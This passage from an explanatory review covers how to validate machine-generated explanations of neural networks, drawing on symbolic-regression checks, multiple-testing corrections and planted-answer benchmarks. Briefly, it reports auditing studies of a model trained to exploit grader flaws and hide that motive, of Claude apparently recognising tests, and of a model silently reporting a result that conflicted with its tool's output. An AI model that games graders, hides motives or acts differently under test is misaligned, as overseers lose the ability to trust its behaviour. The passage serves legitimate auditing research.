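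Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the rebuilding, but this raised the reward without improving the results of the separate audit. The proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the subject model instead. It attaches simple linear classifiers to an internal layer, each of which predicts a chosen fact, such as whether a certain word has occurred recently. The subject model then minimises

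language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets the balance, so it learns to keep those facts easy to read from its activations. New NLAs for the story models then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no codes appeared. In the real language model Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6 to 44 per cent. A separate probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

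For 64 chosen words, RECAP reduced language-modelling performance by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. But it has to be used while the subject model is being trained, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. It didn't help with words outside the chosen set, so it would not expose a hidden aim that nobody had thought to include. It also shows only that an activation stores a fact, not that the model uses it.

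### Findings that other methods confirmed

The developers recommend reading NLA explanations for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to test. Their best example comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

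In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. In a third case, the researchers edited an explanation, changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", then added the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited explanations to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

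Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also describes an auditing game in which researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it and to hide this motive. Without seeing the training data, auditing agents with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for agents with other tools. Because the researchers knew the motive, they could check the agents' answers.

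Results from other tests with known answers are mixed. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could usually identify an essay writer's native language better from NLA explanations than from the essay itself. But longer training and better designs did not help NLAs show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing also cite earlier work in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

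The hardest claims to check are about unspoken beliefs. According to Anthropic, explanations indicated that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The rate fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would look the same if the activation merely registered artificial wording. They add that independent checks exist mainly for ordinary behaviour and are missing for the hidden beliefs and aims that auditors most want NLAs to reveal.

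## How should a machine-generated explanation be validated?

A claim about a model's hidden aims can't be checked against a known answer. A physicist who fits a formula to an unfamiliar system has much the same problem. Users of symbolic regression rely on a few standard checks, each of which catches errors that others miss.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for fitting, choosing and final testing | Formulas that follow noise, and luck in the choice | Laws that hold only where the data lie |
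| Tests outside the sampled range | Many of those local laws | Errors still further out |
| Repeated runs | Results that depend on the random starting point | Errors that every run shares |
| Known constraints, such as units or background theory | Formulas that cannot be right | Wrong formulas that obey the constraints |
| Problems with known answers | Faults in the program or its score | Difficulties that the test problems lack |

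### Checking formulas

For the first check, the researcher divides the data into three parts. The program fits the constants on the first part. The researcher then uses the second part to choose among the candidate formulas and tests the chosen one once on the third. The third part is necessary because choosing a formula is also a search, so it can overfit the second part.

The system in *AI Descartes* combines symbolic regression with a theorem prover, and one of its test cases was Kepler's third law. The law gives the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other:

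p = √(4π²d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))),

where d is the distance between them and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. From data on the solar system, the search found p = √(0.1319·d³) in rescaled units, which was within 0.7 per cent of every measurement. The formula leaves out both masses because all the planets orbit the same Sun, which is far heavier than any of them. To find such gaps, the system widens the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten and checks whether the formula's error grows. The error grew for both masses, so the formula is adequate for our solar system but not for heavier bodies.

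A formula can also fail between the data points. After the researchers added planets of other stars, one candidate formula was within 11 per cent of the theoretical period at every point. But the data lacked some combinations of values within the same ranges, such as a heavy planet close to a heavy star, and over all combinations the error reached more than 550 times the correct value.

Checking candidate formulas against background theory can change which one ranks best. For pairs of stars, the candidate with the smallest error on the data (0.0023) was a long expression that depended on all three variables in the wrong way. The formula √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) had a larger error (0.0058), but it was the closest to the theory and the only one to pass the widening test for both masses and the distance.

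Simpler constraints can also expose a wrong formula. One dataset recorded how much gas sticks to a surface at pressure p. The formula (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p) had a relative error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for p/(0.00927p + 0.0759). But at p = 0.1 the first formula gives −66, a negative amount of gas, while the second gives 1.3. Checking units can help in the same way, since a formula that adds a mass to a distance must be wrong, but a fitted constant with its own units can hide the mismatch.

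The theorem prover ran out of time on nine of the 14 gas formulas, including two with the right form for a surface that holds gas at two kinds of site. The method also assumes that the background theory is complete and correct. When the researchers replaced Einstein's assumption that the speed of light is constant with a Newtonian one, every formula they had found for the slowing of moving clocks contradicted the revised theory. They took this as evidence against the Newtonian assumption, but a physicist who trusted Newton would have rejected the formulas instead.

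Problems with known answers test the program rather than a single formula, and they too must be ones not used to develop it. The 100 textbook equations that AI Feynman had recovered were treated as training data, and the program was then tested, unchanged, on 20 new ones. According to *SynPAT*, it recovered 90 per cent of these. Eureqa recovered 15 per cent, down from 71 per cent on the first set. The new equations were evidently harder, but AI Feynman still did better than Eureqa.

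### A procedure for network explanations

Most of these checks have a counterpart for networks. The procedure below applies them to the feature with an activation of 10 on "Saturday", 4 on "Sunday" and 0 elsewhere. Several steps follow the reporting workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

1. *Fix the claim and its scope.* "The feature is active on 'Saturday' and 'Sunday' in English news articles" is a claim about inputs. "The model uses the feature to write about weekends" is a claim about outputs and needs a different test. The researcher also states in advance how strong an activation counts as active and what result would refute the claim.
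2. *Log every hypothesis tried.* The log includes rejected descriptions, revisions and changes to the pass mark. Without it, a reader cannot judge how much luck the search had.
3. *Choose on one set.* The explainer may revise its description against these texts as often as it likes.
4. *Test once on fresh data.* The new texts come from other documents and include weak activations and near misses, such as "Tuesday". If the description fails and the explainer revises it, the next version needs another fresh set.
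5. *Compare with a null model.* A random network that earns equally good descriptions shows that the score is no evidence of learning.
6. *Intervene.* The best intervention is one for which rival explanations predict different results. To find out whether the feature responds to the day or to the weekend setting, the researcher can replace "Saturday" with "Tuesday" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. For a claim about outputs, the researcher changes the activation itself.
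7. *Predict new cases.* Before running the model, the researcher writes down what the feature should do with "Sat.", the Spanish "sábado" or a character named Saturday. This corresponds to testing a formula outside its sampled range.
8. *Report failures with the result.* The report gives the failed predictions, the number of hypotheses in the log and the remaining uncertainty. A description that gets 18 of 20 fresh texts right may have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. If two circuits pass every test, the report describes both.

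A researcher can still pick a claim so modest that it can hardly fail, or allow only a short list of candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its workflow does not prevent these choices, but it requires researchers to disclose them so that readers can treat them as assumptions.

### A second test for the 50 descriptions

Steps 3 and 4 remove most of the false labels in the earlier example, in which an explainer writes 50 worthless descriptions for each of 10,000 features. After one test on 20 texts with a pass mark of 15, roughly 6,500 features have a false label. If the researcher then tests each of those labels once on 20 fresh texts, each passes by chance with probability 0.0207, so about 134 false labels remain.

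Correcting the first test for the number of attempts would not have worked. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 500,000 descriptions, each description would need a p-value of at most 0.0000001, and even a perfect score on 20 texts has a p-value of about 0.000001, about ten times that limit. The fresh test avoids this problem because it involves only one description per feature.

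In the version of the example where 1,000 features have a correct description, about 6,800 labels reach the second test, and 5,800 of them are false. The researcher can use more texts or apply a correction to the second test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false labels among those accepted. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and accepts the k labels with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false-discovery rate stays at or below 5 per cent.

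Suppose a judge with a correct description gets each text right with probability 0.85, and all 1,000 correct descriptions reach the second test. The judge would then get at least 16 texts right for about 864 labels. The p-value for a score of 16 is 0.0059, just below the limit of 0.05·864/6,836 = 0.0063. The p-value for a score of 15 is well above its own limit, so the procedure raises the pass mark to 16.

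| Second test | Correct labels kept | False labels kept | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 texts, 15 right | 933 | 121 | 11% |
| 20 texts, Benjamini–Hochberg (16 right) | 830 | 34 | 4% |
| 20 texts, Bonferroni (20 right) | 39 | 0 | about 0% |
| 40 texts, 30 right | 970 | 6 | under 1% |

With 20 texts, both corrections remove correct labels along with false ones, and Bonferroni discards nearly all labels. Doubling the number of texts leaves fewer false labels and keeps more correct ones. None of these rules would remove the "sea" description of the "blue" neuron if the fresh texts came from the same travel books.

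### Networks with planted answers

More data also cannot reveal a fault in the formula used to score explanations. For example, the formula printed in Schmidt and Lipson's paper gave all their candidates the same score. Researchers can look for such faults by testing the formula on a system they built and whose workings they know.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The letter-counting task in the agent experiments comes from one of the paper's programs. The compiler turns the step that marks each "x" into a block of neurons and the step that averages the marks into an attention head, so a correct explanation has to recover both steps.

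Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to six without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded each item's target position differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

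In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to follow a known program. During training, they copy a component's activation from one input into a run on another, make the matching swap in the program, and adjust the network until the two outputs agree. They also swap activations outside the circuit meant to implement the program, and penalise any change in the output. Without this penalty, components outside the circuit performed part of the computation. The collection contains 86 small transformers. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

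Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC and subnetwork probing, two methods for finding circuits that had seemed about equally good on circuits found by hand. On 16 planted circuits, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), but the way the networks were built may have contributed to this. ACDC uses interventions, while subnetwork probing uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks matched their target programs perfectly.

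Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not work on large language models. The networks' small gradients weaken that argument, because they could make a method fail for a reason that is absent from ordinary networks. Success on the benchmark is an even less reliable guide to how a method will perform on large language models, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders.

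*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations against known answers, using more than 2,000 functions that an agent can query but not inspect. Some are formulas, some rearrange text, and some imitate neurons by scoring how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Current models would probably do better, but the types of error are still relevant. The agent often missed local exceptions, for example in a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. It also tended to start by testing words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a detector for arachnids.

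The scoring method affected the results as much as the agent did. For functions that rearrange text, a judge read the agent's description and chose which of three input-output pairs matched it. The agent scored 82 per cent on this test, where guessing would give 33. When Schwettmann and colleagues ran the agent's code for the same functions and required exact matches, the agent scored 23 per cent. Some of that gap may come from programming errors, but vague or slightly wrong descriptions also passed the judge's test.

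Testing a description by running it as code can also be too lenient. One numerical function drops sharply from about 9.7 to 0.7 near an input of 5.7. The agent's own measurements showed the drop, but its description placed the drop between −6 and 0, so for an input of 3 its code returns 0.7 instead of 9.7. Averaged evenly over the permitted range of −128 to 128, the squared error is only about 4 per cent of the function's mean square. The benchmark accepts anything below 10 per cent, so the description would pass despite misplacing the function's only interesting feature.

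### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers can't plant answers for behaviour that a model develops by itself, but they can test whether an explanation predicts what the model will do next. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to do this. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function named randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

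CHIVE tests roughly 10 to 15 such edits for each behaviour. Before the experiments begin, it fixes a yes-or-no question for measuring the behaviour. A model without access to the outcome describes each edit. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the behaviour's rate changes by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changes by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent chose to test them. The researchers also remove vague causes, edits that change several things at once, and results that a second attempt does not reproduce.

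They then used these results to evaluate interpretability tools. A predictor read the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Exchange only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
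|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only 0.6 per cent of the true claims came with an NLA statement that one caused the other.

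Some outputs were misleading. In one exchange about the goals that Twitch streamers set, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's text referred to examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Plausible explanations can also do harm when they are produced without reading activations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong.

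This tests for causes in the prompt, so a tool could fail and still describe an activation correctly. The researchers also barred the tools from changing activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, argues that tools may be most useful where nobody can write a suitable edit to the prompt. For example, to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, a researcher would need a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm. But a tool's output is hardest to check in those cases. The announcement recommends treating causal claims based on such outputs as only "suggestive evidence" for now.

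### How networks differ from nature

Researchers who study neural networks have two large advantages over natural scientists. They can test each revision of an explanation on fresh texts, so they don't have to reuse a held-out set until it is no longer an independent test. They can also intervene exactly, setting one activation to a chosen value while leaving everything else at that point in the computation unchanged, and repeat the run with the same result.

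An exact intervention can still create a state that never occurs in normal use, and its result can depend on the replacement value. The report should therefore state the replacement used and, where possible, compare two kinds. The result depends on the replacement even in InterpBench, where the correct circuits are planted. Replacing the activations of components outside those circuits with averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did for some components.

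Even with plentiful data, researchers must also choose which texts to use. A description may be right for news articles and wrong for computer code, and testing it on a million more news articles would not reveal the error. No single natural population of texts determines which kinds of text matter. The scope in step 1 therefore has to name the source of the texts, and step 7 should go beyond that source.

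Using a judge to score explanations written in words adds a source of error that formulas don't have, because two judges can read the same sentence differently. Khan and colleagues checked their language-model judges against people, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the quality of descriptions, agreement was 0.76 between the judges and people, and 0.83 between two people. This is good agreement, but the judges were given the right answer, which no judge has for an ordinary feature. A researcher can at least choose the judge before seeing any scores and repeat the final test with a second judge.

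Natural science has more background theory to test explanations against than the study of neural networks does. No accepted theory specifies which features a language model must contain, so there is no close equivalent of deriving Kepler's law from Newton's. The network's design still rules out some explanations. For example, a block of neurons processes one position at a time, so it cannot compare two words unless an attention head has already brought information about both to the same position. Like checking the units in an equation, checking an explanation against the network's design can refute it but not confirm it.

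### The objections of cost and of harm to exploration

Validation adds work to a method valued for labeling millions of features cheaply, but the fresh test costs very little. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection, scoring the 500,000 descriptions in the example on 20 texts each would cost about $590, and the second test of one description per feature would add about $12. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some null models need no retraining and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty.

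Other steps, such as training an autoencoder on each random network, are expensive. CHIVE's investigations cost about $1.90 each for evaluation data, so investigating 100,000 features in a similar way would cost about $190,000. It makes sense to give every label a fresh test and to reserve interventions and detailed predictions for explanations someone intends to rely on.

The second objection is that strict rules could discourage exploration. Researchers often find interesting things without starting from a fixed claim, and requiring one might stop them. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses. The procedure above requires only a log of such work, because the explainer can try anything before the final test. The strict steps begin when a researcher wants to present a hypothesis as a finding.

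Karvonen and colleagues also question how much interpretability tools help in finding hypotheses. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each for five guesses at the cause. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. If plausible causes are that easy to guess, finding out which one is right is the harder task.

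Four cases are a small sample, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. The models also started from a behaviour that someone had already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help earlier, for example by scanning many transcripts for unusual readings that a person would otherwise never examine.
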